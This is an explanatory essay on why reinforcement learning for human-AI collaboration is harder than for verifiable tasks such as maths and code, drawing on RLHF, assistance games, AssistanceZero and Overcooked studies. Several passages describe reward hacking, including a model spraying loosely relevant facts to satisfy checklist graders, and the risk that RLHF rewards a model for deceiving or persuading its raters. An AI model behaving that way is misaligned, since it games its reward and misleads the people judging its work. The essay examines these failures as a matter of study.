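# Why reinforcement learning for collaboration is harder than for verifiable tasks

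## How does a reward train a model, and what makes a task verifiable?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scorer gives the action a number, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it as the last large stage of training. It suits mathematics and programming especially well because a second program can often compute the score. No such program exists to score how well a model works with a person, which causes much of the difficulty in training a collaborative model.

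*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the usual order of training as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. In pretraining and fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it learns from text it produces itself. A person or program only has to score that text, not write an ideal answer for the model to copy. This saves a lot of labour, but it means that what the model learns depends heavily on the score.

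### Policy, rollout and reward

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward.

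For a chess program the state is the board. For a language model, as Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, set it up, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. In the standard setting a single reward arrives only when the reply is complete. If x is the prompt, y the whole reply and R(x, y) the reward, then training tries to maximise

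J = E[ R(x, y) ]

where E means the average over prompts from the training set and over the replies that the policy samples. One complete attempt is a *rollout*. It may be a ten-line answer to a maths problem, a coding session with hundreds of steps, or an entire conversation.

The formula leaves R open. Su and Wu list some typical choices: human preference scores, indicators of whether an answer is correct, and metrics of coherence and relevance. These are very different things to put one's trust in, but the machinery treats them all alike. The step from a score to a change in the model runs through an identity that Belomestny and colleagues count among the field's basic tools, the log-derivative trick:

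∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to the reply y, and ∇ gives the direction to move the model's weights to increase a quantity fastest. Each sampled reply contributes an update toward making that reply more likely, multiplied by its reward R. The equation doesn't depend on how the scorer arrived at R, so it applies equally whether R comes from a proof checker, a human rater or a coin toss.

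### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A task is *verifiable* when a program can check its result against an answer, a test or a rule. Training on such tasks goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method for which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) cites Lambert and colleagues. A common version runs like this:

1. Take a problem whose answer is on file.
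2. Have the policy write several complete answers. Sampling involves chance, so the answers differ.
3. Run the checker on each one: compare the final number with the key, or run the code against its tests.
4. Convert the scores into *advantages*, which express how much better or worse each answer did than the others.
5. Adjust the weights so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely. Then take the next problem.

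Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The policy writes four answers. The first and last end in 5050, which is correct, and the other two end in 5000 and 5100, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantage of an answer is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the four advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers it for every token in the two wrong ones.

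This is the group-relative method, best known from GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It judges each answer against the policy's average performance on the same problem. If only one of the four answers had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer would then get an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success affects the policy more than a common one. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero, so the policy learns only from problems where some of its answers are right and others wrong.

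The method is crude because it gives the whole answer one number. If a correct solution includes half a page on an approach that failed, that half page gets credit too. Developers can tolerate this in mathematics because they can repeat the procedure so many times that these accidents average out.

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab trained its first public language model with reinforcement learning on more than 30 million rollouts (*Inkling*, 2026). The model's score on a set of reasoning tests rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training. Automatic scoring makes training on this scale practical, since a human marker who spent one minute on each rollout and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than 250 years to score them all.

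### The same procedure on a draft

Now suppose the policy gets the request "help me improve this draft", with a two-page job application letter attached. Steps 1 and 2 still work, except that there is no answer on file. The policy writes four replies. One rewrites the whole letter in smoother prose. Another corrects only the grammar. A third asks who will read the letter and what the writer is worried about. The last praises the opening and suggests cutting the second page.

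The process fails at step 3 because there is no answer key to compare the four replies with. A program could count the remaining spelling mistakes, measure the length, or confirm that each reply contains a letter, and step 4 could turn any of these scores into advantages. The arithmetic would be correct, but the model would be trained for something other than giving the best reply. Which reply is best depends on whether the writer wants to keep their own voice, whether the deadline is in ten minutes, and whether they already know the person who will read the letter. The writer could explain some of this if asked, but will discover some of it only when they see a suggestion and dislike it.

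Thinking Machines Lab's *The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026) identifies two traits shared by chess and mathematics, where AI advances quickly without human participation. The goal is "static and expressible", and no knowledge is hidden, since the rules are universal and everyone can see the board. The draft's goal, by contrast, shifts as the work goes on, and much of the relevant knowledge is in the writer's head. The company sells tools for customising models to people's own knowledge, so it has an interest in presenting this distinction as sharp. Real software projects also have shifting goals and unwritten requirements, and their automated tests check much less than the whole job. Still, the two traits explain why chess and mathematics have an answer key and the draft does not.

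### Learning from human preferences

When nobody can write a checker, the standard approach is to ask people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) starts with the difficulty of writing a reward by hand, for example for a household robot. People who couldn't write a formula for that reward can often tell which of two attempts they prefer. Comparing attempts is also much easier than demonstrating the task, and people don't need to be good at a task to judge it. Two groups independently introduced the idea of learning from these preferences in 2011, and it later became a standard part of training chatbots, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

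The usual procedure has two stages. First, raters see a prompt with two replies, A and B, and pick the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a *reward model*, a second model that assigns a score r to any reply. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) ) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)) )

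Replies with equal scores each win half the time. If one reply leads by 1 point, raters should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2 points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model already scored the chosen reply 2 points above the other and 2.13 if it scored it 2 points below, and the scores move much more in the second case.

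Two properties of this formula matter for collaboration. First, its predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A high score therefore means only that raters would probably choose the reply over the alternatives, and the reply may still be poor if the alternatives are worse. Second, the formula places all replies on one scale for all raters. If half the raters love a full rewrite of their letter and the other half hate it, the best fit is a tie, the same result as if no rater had a preference.

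In the second stage the reward model takes the place of the checker, and the policy trains against it. Kaufmann and colleagues point out the practical benefits of the split. Developers can test the reward model separately, and it can score any number of new replies that no human has looked at. It can also be wrong about them. It learned from replies of the kind that the starting model wrote, and its scores for very different text are closer to guesses. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximise the average of

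r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a reply that the policy now produces ten times as readily as the starting model did loses 0.23 points, and one that it produces a thousand times as readily loses 0.69. Averaged over replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Belomestny and colleagues note that penalties of this kind also tend to make optimisation more stable. They slow the drift. They do nothing to correct a reward model that is mistaken about replies close to home.

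The two approaches can be combined. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* has a policy write out long reasoning before it answers, as models do in mathematics, and takes the reward from a reward model. One model trained this way, Llama-3.1-8B, switched from planning its answers with checklist-like outlines to listing constraints, grouping themes and revising. So the training loop carries over well enough to tasks without an answer key. But final performance depended critically on the choice of reward model and the mix of prompts. A task with an answer key, such as summing the numbers from 1 to 100, doesn't require choosing a reward model.

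### Proxies and reward hacking

A rater's choice between two replies is a *proxy* for helpfulness, meaning a measurable quantity that developers reward in place of the quality they want. Passing a test suite is likewise a proxy for working software. A good proxy rises and falls with the desired quality in most ordinary cases, but training does not stay within those cases. It strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, including, as Kaufmann and colleagues put it, behaviours that usually go along with the true objective but have no value in themselves.

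The result is *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or even while damaging it. Thinking Machines Lab describes an example from the training of Inkling. For complicated requests with no single right answer, an automated grader scored each response against a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Such checklists mostly reward completeness, and a model can exploit them by "spraying plausibly relevant facts", some of which may match an item. The company added a second grader, which searches the web to verify each factual claim and penalises the ones that fail.

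That fix was possible because factual claims are fairly easy to check. If a model learned to overuse encouragement or clarifying questions, it is much less clear what the second grader would look up. Human feedback doesn't solve this problem either. Kaufmann and colleagues report an ongoing debate over whether RLHF gives a model an incentive to manipulate the people who supply the feedback, or to exploit their errors of judgement. Users' own ratings raise the same concern more sharply.

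### What "good collaboration" may mean

"Good collaboration" can mean at least three different things, so anyone looking for a proxy for it first has to decide what they mean.

- **The joint result** is what the partners produce together. For the job application, it is the quality of the finished letter.
- **Co-working quality** is how well they worked together on the way: how they divided the work, whether each told the other what they needed to know, and how much effort was wasted.
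- **Rapport** is the felt quality of the working relationship, such as mutual attention, ease and trust.

These often go together, but not always. A model that ignores the writer and rewrites the letter from scratch may produce the best letter with almost no co-working, and leave the writer unable to defend it at the interview. An enjoyable hour of conversation may not improve the draft. Two colleagues who irritate each other may still divide a job sensibly and finish it early. A developer who rewards the joint result rewards only that, and how much the rest improves with it is an empirical question.

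### Verifiability is a matter of degree

The joint result is sometimes the easiest of these to check, since two partners can work on a task that has an answer key. But even then, the check can be incomplete. A formal proof is close to the best case, because a program can check every step. A maths problem with a numerical answer is a little worse, because only the final answer is checked, so bad reasoning that reaches the right number earns full reward. Software tests cover only some inputs. When Thinking Machines Lab ran Inkling on Terminal Bench 2.1, a benchmark of coding tasks for AI agents, it found that web search had contaminated a small number of solutions, and it scored those as zero. The tests alone would presumably have passed them.

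Forecasting is harder to verify. The company trained Inkling to give well-calibrated probabilities by reinforcement learning on a large collection of real-world questions whose outcomes were already known. It scored the forecasts with *proper scoring rules*, formulas that give the best expected score to an honest probability. One such rule penalises the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 100% receives 0.30. The scoring is exact, but it is informative only over many questions, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten.

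The company handled admissions of ignorance in a similar way. On short factual questions, it set the rewards so that answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only when the model is likely to be right. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0 (illustrative numbers, not the company's), guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% confident. Knowing when to say "I don't know" is almost as checkable here as arithmetic, even though it sounds like a matter of character, because each question has a known answer.

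Checklists that an AI judge applies rank below forecasts, and preferences between pairs of replies rank lower still. "Help me improve this draft" ranks near the bottom as a whole, although parts of it, such as removing spelling mistakes, rank near the top.

### Why developers want collaborative models anyway

Some developers want collaborative models because, in much real work, people cannot state everything they need at the start and then walk away. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* made this argument in May 2026, when the company previewed a system that listens, watches and speaks at the same time. The system handles input and output in 200-millisecond slices and passes harder problems to a second model that reasons in the background. The company complains that AI laboratories often treat autonomous work as the most important capability. It also quotes documentation in which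 another developer wrote that the benefits of a recent frontier model were less clear when people worked with it interactively.

Thinking Machines Lab has disclosed little about how it trained the system. It trained the interaction model from scratch, with the audio and image components learning alongside the main network. For safety training, it generated spoken refusals with a text-to-speech model and used an automated attack program to produce refusals across longer conversations. It has not stated what reward it used, whether it applied reinforcement learning to interaction, or what examples of people working together the model learned from. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* (2026), a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. The detailed account of 30 million rollouts concerns Inkling, which the company designed largely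 to serve as the background reasoner, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits "a large, unified RL run" for part of that later model's gains. The company has therefore described reinforcement learning only for the models that solve problems, not for the one that talks to the user.

Thinking Machines Lab has disclosed more about testing. Two of its benchmarks check whether the model speaks at the right moment. Each test item has one expected meaning and one time window, and an AI judge marks whether the model met them. The benchmarks cover timing but only a small part of working together. In *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026), the company offered outside researchers grants of $100,000 each and listed how to evaluate real-time interaction as the first research direction.

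## What changes when the task is to work with someone?

Speaking at the right moment is only one part of working with someone, and much of the rest is just as hard to score, even in a slow exchange of typed messages. The training loop for mathematics relies on four conditions, none of which holds when a model helps someone with a job application letter: the goal exists before the work starts, the policy alone produces the answer, developers can repeat the same problem as often as they like, and the score is ready when the attempt ends.

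### A goal that only the partner knows

As with the letter, part of the goal may emerge only during the work. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* describes how Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, sometimes writes essays with a language model. He gives it an outline and asks for one passage at a time. For the first four paragraphs or so, all its suggestions are bad. Its suggestions for the next paragraph become good only after he rewrites a whole paragraph and shows the model his version. The model loses what it learned when the session ends. A program that checked the early drafts against Patel's outline might well have passed the drafts he rejected.

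Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this situation a mathematical form, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and an assistant, who act in a shared world. There is a set of possible goals, and the real one, θ, is visible only to the human. The assistant starts with a probability for each possibility. Both players receive the same reward, and both try to maximise

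J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

Here, s is the situation at step t, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the assistant, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less. The formula doesn't directly reward teaching or learning, but because the two players share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. After seeing this choice, the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of both. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human working alone should make two paperclips, worth 1.04, since one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that assumes the human is choosing as if alone learns from the two paperclips only that θ is above 0.5. If all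 values were equally likely beforehand, its best estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are actually worth 46.8. Suppose the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.04. If the robot understands that this signals a weak preference, it makes 50 of both, which are worth 50, or 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern when they solved larger games. The human's best actions served partly to teach the robot, and the robot did better when it interpreted them that way. So an assistant's best behavior depends on how its partner expects to be understood.

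### The right objective, but no score

In the assistance game, the assistant's objective is to do what the person wants while accounting for its uncertainty about what that is. This is the right objective, but training still requires a numerical reward after each attempt, and R can't be computed without θ. In the letter example, θ exists only in the writer's head, and it may not be fully formed even there.

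To use the formula, a designer has to supply a list of possible goals, a probability for each, a rule that turns a goal into a score, and a model of how the person behaves. This is easy in a simulation, where researchers choose the goal θ and hide it from the assistant. With a real writer, someone would first have to write the goal down, and if anyone could do that, the task would already have an answer key.

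Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also define θ as static. A writer who realises halfway through the letter that they would rather apply for a different job doesn't fit this definition. A designer could let θ change, but would then need a rule for telling whether the person has learned what they want or the assistant has talked them into wanting something else.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the game to conversation. The possible goals are now described in ordinary language, and the goal determines the reward for how the conversation ends. The assistant needs a fixed model of the user to work out whether a clarifying question is worth asking. In the tests, this model differed from the program that simulated the user. That is more realistic than giving the assistant perfect knowledge of its partner, but somebody still had to specify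 the simulated user's intent.

### Two authors, one result

If a model helps edit a job application letter and the writer gets an interview, the reason may be the model's edits, the writer's own second draft, or the writer's ten years of experience. A score for the result doesn't separate these causes. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) showed how much difficulty this causes, even when the score is exact.

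In one assistance game, a human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. They work in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Only the human sees the blueprint. The assistant sees the blocks and the human's actions, and the two can't talk. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, where earlier studies had fewer than 20. The shared reward is the reduction in the number of steps still needed to finish the house, so a correct block earns +1 and a wrong one −1, whoever places it.

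The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant easily learned to build houses when it was given the blueprint, but learned to do almost nothing without it. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy, because it depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and because even a sensible guess about the next block was sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant stopped placing them.

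They then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. This reduces the noise but changes the game being solved, and they warn in a footnote that it could be dangerous. An assistant that earns points only for its own blocks has a reason to stop the human from placing any. Even with this change and extra training to encourage correct blocks, the assistant trained with PPO was barely helpful.

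AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the human will do next. The program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does, and learns from the moves that the search favours. The results with a simulated human were:

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the human |
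|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| PPO, shared reward | 0% | 203 |
| PPO, best variant | 7% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 27% | 158 |

The choice of simulated human mattered too. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that only maximised reward built faster than people but predicted human actions poorly. The models that best imitated the recordings predicted actions well but had finished only 71% of the house after 20 minutes, when real people had finished 95%. A model combining imitation and planning reached 91%, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

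Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert, in varying order. They rated helpfulness on a 5-point scale, and the averages were 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Some were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

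This is good evidence that an assistant can learn to help with a goal it can't see. But the network learned to guess blueprints from games in which the computer had stored the true one, so training still relied on a known correct answer, hidden only from the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out a full comparison with RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge one action at a time. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is unclear how a rater would decide whether a step left was more useful than a step up.

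They sketch how the method might work for language models. Developers would collect written descriptions of tasks, have one model play a person with such a task, and have another judge whether the conversation completed it. For coding, hidden tests could replace the judge. For the letter, an AI judge would have to provide the score, and the written description would have to include what the writer hadn't yet thought of. Even a perfect score for the finished letter wouldn't show which partner or which message deserved the credit, a problem that methods for crediting single turns try to solve.

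### A partner who cannot be reset or copied

The group-relative method scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. An arithmetic problem stays the same between attempts, but a writer who has read three replies to "help me improve this draft" has changed by the time the fourth arrives, perhaps because the second contained a good idea. This difficulty grows in longer conversations. To compare four possible replies at the tenth message, developers would need four copies of the writer, each of whom had been through the same nine messages and had not seen the other replies.

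People also adapt to the model. After a few poor suggestions, the writer may give narrower instructions, check every change or stop asking, so the model's behaviour affects the conditions it later works in. Chess programs can prepare for unfamiliar opponents by practising against themselves, since a strategy that holds up against the best possible opponent does at least as well against a weaker one. In cooperative tasks, doing well with a copy of oneself doesn't guarantee doing well with other partners. Two copies of a robot may learn always to step to the left when they meet in a corridor, and then bump into every person who steps to the right.

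Patel made a more general version of this point in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He asked why AI had been slower to master computer use, such as ordering goods on a website, than coding. It is easy to check whether the right item was ordered, but he answered that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way every time. A thousand coding agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried to practise on its checkout page.

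Computer use is an imperfect test of this idea because Patel also mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data, and expects progress once AI can build accurate copies of the websites. His argument is stronger for tasks that nobody can copy, such as running a business or winning an election. Their results take months or years, and no one can rerun them repeatedly with one decision changed. Working with a particular person has the same problem on a smaller scale. A user simulator can stand in for the person, but the policy then learns to work with the simulator rather than with the person.

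One of Patel's examples suggests a way around the problem when exchanges are very short. The code editor Cursor has an autocomplete model that keeps learning from which suggested edits programmers accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers don't have to be reset, because another one arrives within a fraction of a second. But the model learns the same thing for everyone. Patel has yet to see a system of this kind learn different things for different users, which someone writing a letter would need.

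### How many conversations would it take?

Suppose a developer has two versions of a model and wants to know which is the better partner. People talk to one version for half an hour and then rate it on a 10-point scale. Ratings vary a lot, because people have different tasks, moods and standards, so let the standard deviation be 2 points. Suppose also that the newer version really is better, by 0.3 points. These numbers are illustrative. The number of conversations needed for each version is about

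n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation and d the true difference. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With σ = 2 and d = 0.3, n is about 700. That is 350 hours of conversation for each version, or 700 hours for the comparison. A program that checks a maths answer takes a fraction of a second.

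The number of conversations needed to detect a difference grows quickly as the difference shrinks. Detecting an improvement of 0.15 points would take about 2,800 conversations per version. Laidlaw and colleagues could use just 16 people because they were looking for a much larger gap, 1.4 points between two assistants on a 5-point scale. With a standard deviation of about 1, about ten people per assistant are enough to detect a gap of that size.

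Having each person try both versions would reduce the number of conversations needed, by half if a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5. But by the second conversation, people know more about their task and about working with a model. Laidlaw and colleagues varied the order, which balances this effect across the group but doesn't remove it for each person.

Training can use noisy scores, without proof that each small change is an improvement, because the errors partly cancel over many updates. But it needs a great many scores. If each of Inkling's 30 million rollouts were a half-hour conversation with a person, they would take 7,500 people working full-time for a year.

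### Effects that appear after the conversation

Suppose a student asks for help with physics homework. One model gives a clear solution, and another asks questions until the student finds it. The first probably produces better homework and perhaps gets a better rating. But the better partner may be the one whose student does better on an exam three months later, without help. Trust and dependence also develop slowly. A person who stops checking the model's work saves time until the model makes a serious mistake.

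*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives an example of such a delay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. A developer who waited that long for a reward would be scoring a model no longer in use, and by then many other things would have affected the result.

Some late effects fall on people who weren't in the conversation. *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic's account of how AI is speeding up the company's research, quotes an employee on the small favours that colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run. Asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is faster and leaves no one owing a favour, but the employee calls each request to it "a lost bid for human collaboration". Claude could deserve full marks in every one of those sessions, and the team might still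 end up knowing each other less well. This is one person's impression, and the loss would be hard to turn into a reward because no single session caused it.

### Partners who want different things

Some writers love a full rewrite and others hate it, so a reward model with one scale for everybody can't reflect both preferences. The model being trained could ask writers what they want or learn each person's taste, but a reward averaged over people does little to encourage either.

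Training for collaboration gets harder when several people share a task. A manager asks for a firm email to a supplier, a colleague who has to work with that supplier wants it softened, and the supplier wants to be paid. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) describes how current assistants are built on the assumption of a single user. The standard chat format has one "user" role for human input, and training optimises the reply to that user. The assistance game has the same limit because it includes only one human, whose reward the assistant shares completely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending it to groups with competing goals. Someone would then have to decide how much each person's wishes count, and more data about the supplier would not settle that question of fairness.

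### The policy can influence its scorer

When a person judges the model's work, the model can raise its reward by persuading them, which is impossible with an answer key. Someone who asked for help because they were unsure about their letter may believe a model that confidently says the new opening is much stronger, and give it a high rating. Laidlaw and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of RLHF, since raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful actions and training may therefore reward deception. An assistance game removes this incentive because the reward depends on the human's real goal, not on what they say about it. This holds only as long as something other than the human's opinion measures progress towards the goal. If the reward comes from users' ratings, the policy again gains by influencing them.

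### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Developers could avoid most of these difficulties if training on mathematics and code also made models better collaborators. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), gives a reason to expect only limited transfer. In pretraining, a model learns up to 16 bits of information from each token at first and about 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, it writes 10,000 tokens or more and then learns at most one bit. Ord hypothesizes that this is enough for great depth on the trained tasks but not for the breadth that pretraining gave. He points to DeepMind's game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another.

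Ord presents this as a best guess. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and partial credit can carry more than one bit. Some bits are also more valuable than others, since knowing whether a plan worked matters more than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's comment online. Still, by his accounting, collaboration seems to provide even less information than verifiable tasks. If ratings follow a bell curve, a single rating in the example with 700 conversations carries about 0.004 bits about which version is better.

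Ord was responding to optimism at the AI companies. He quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who described the arrival of reinforcement learning as one more change in "the underlying thing that is being scaled". Anthropic went further in June 2026, reporting that every capability it can measure has followed the same rising curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

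Those are large gains on work that was hard to specify, and they count against any strong version of Ord's view. They are weaker evidence about collaboration. An AI judge counted a session as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. By that standard, Patel's co-written essay would be a failure because paragraphs were rewritten, even though those corrections made the later suggestions good. The claim also leaves out anything Anthropic can't measure, which is largely what the dispute is about.

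Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how well training on one kind of task carries over to another. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each and changed only the prompts and the type of reward. One copy practised mathematics with an automatic checker, and another practised open-ended chat with a reward model. On a standard maths test, the two copies scored 79.8% and 79.2%. On AlpacaEval, which compares models' replies to open-ended requests, the untrained model scored 4.3%, the maths copy 29.9% and the chat copy 61.2%. Maths practice therefore improved conversation, but by less than half as much as chat practice did. More maths practice probably wouldn't close the gap, since an earlier model trained with 46 times as many checkable prompts reached only 30.3%.

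AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to score single replies, so a high score doesn't show that a model can work with someone for half an hour. To study what happens after the first reply, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025, *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*) trained a small model on maths problems in the usual way, with one attempt per problem, and then told it to try again whenever it was wrong. On about 70% of the problems it still hadn't solved after five attempts, it had given the same wrong answer every time. Training had concentrated the model's probability on one answer, and asking it to try again did little to change that. Including "try again" in the training raised success over several turns by up to 14%.

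Researchers disagree about how much this kind of practice adds. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that it is unnecessary for mathematics when the earlier turns give the model little information it needs for the final answer, as with feedback like "try again". More detailed feedback may help more. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports training Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths conversations that included feedback in words, then testing it over several turns on visual puzzles, programming and linguistics problems. Its average score rose from about 32 to 39, while ordinary one-attempt training on mathematics left it at 32. This suggests that models can practise responding to a partner's comments on checkable problems and then use that skill elsewhere, at least when the comments are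 about an answer that is simply right or wrong.

Some tasks may look impossible to score only because models still do them badly. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* follows successive models as they try to reproduce an experiment in code. On a pass-or-fail test, nearly every attempt failed until GPT-5, but counting how many of 14 requirements each attempt met showed steady improvement from GPT-3.5 onwards. The early attempts were so poor that a checker would have found little difference between them, so the task looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Some parts of collaboration may look unscorable for the same reason. But the 14 requirements were fixed before the models began, and the writer of the letter can't yet list their requirements.

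## Does a good team result show good teamwork?

A program can score the result of some shared tasks, such as two players building a house from a stored blueprint. If a high score reliably meant that the players had worked well together, developers could train good teamwork by rewarding the score. Researchers have tested this link mostly in games, where they can use a record of every move to trace how a team earned its points.

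### Two kitchens

In the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving station. Both cooks get the points for every soup, whoever made it. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) compares two kitchens. In the first, a counter separates the cooks. One can reach the onions and dishes, and only the other can reach the pots, so they have to pass everything across the counter. The second is a ring-shaped room where each cook can make soup alone. Passing onions across the middle saves walking, but it wastes time if the partner never picks them up.

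To count cooperation separately from soup, Biswas and colleagues used STRIPS, a notation for planning from 1971. It describes an action by its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and its *effects*, the facts that it makes true. Action *a* by one player and a later action *b* by the other form an interdependence when

effects(a) ⊆ preconditions(b)

which means that the first action supplies something the second requires. One cook puts an onion on the counter, with the effect "onion on counter". The other picks it up, which is possible only if there is an onion on the counter.

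The interdependence is *constructive* if it meets two more conditions. First, the object must end up in something the team delivers, so the onion must go into a soup that gets served. Second, the object must not travel in a loop, meaning the giver never gets it back in the same state and the receiver has not already held it in that state.

The count includes only cases where one player's action helps with the other's. Two cooks who agree to make separate soups at opposite ends of the room would score zero, even if that were the sensible way to split the work.

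### Equal scores, different teamwork

Biswas and colleagues applied the count to COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, four agents that other researchers had designed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Each agent's developers had first trained a varied group of practice partners, then trained the agent with them, rewarding it for the team's score.

In the ring-shaped kitchen, COLE and HSP each scored 120 points when playing with a copy of itself. But the COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive hand-overs, while the HSP pair averaged 1.82. Training on the score would have treated the two pairs as equally good.

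For the games with people, the researchers recruited 36 students, used five of them in a pilot and ran the final study with 31. Each played 16 short rounds with AI partners. The averages were:

| Agent | Ring: points | Ring: constructive hand-overs | Ring: human offers ignored | Divided: points | Divided: constructive hand-overs | Divided: human offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
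| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

An "offer" is an action that the agent could have built on, such as putting an onion on the counter. Some of these onions were probably not offers, because people also put things down to free their hands. Still, in the ring-shaped kitchen, the agents left most of them on the counter. The players didn't seem to mind much, and on average they rated their partners' responsiveness there slightly above neutral.

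Points and constructive hand-overs correlated at 0.81 in the divided kitchen and at 0.19 in the ring-shaped one. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in points that goes with variation in hand-overs, about 66% in the divided kitchen and less than 4% in the ring-shaped one. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable proxy for cooperation when the task requires it, but not when it is optional.

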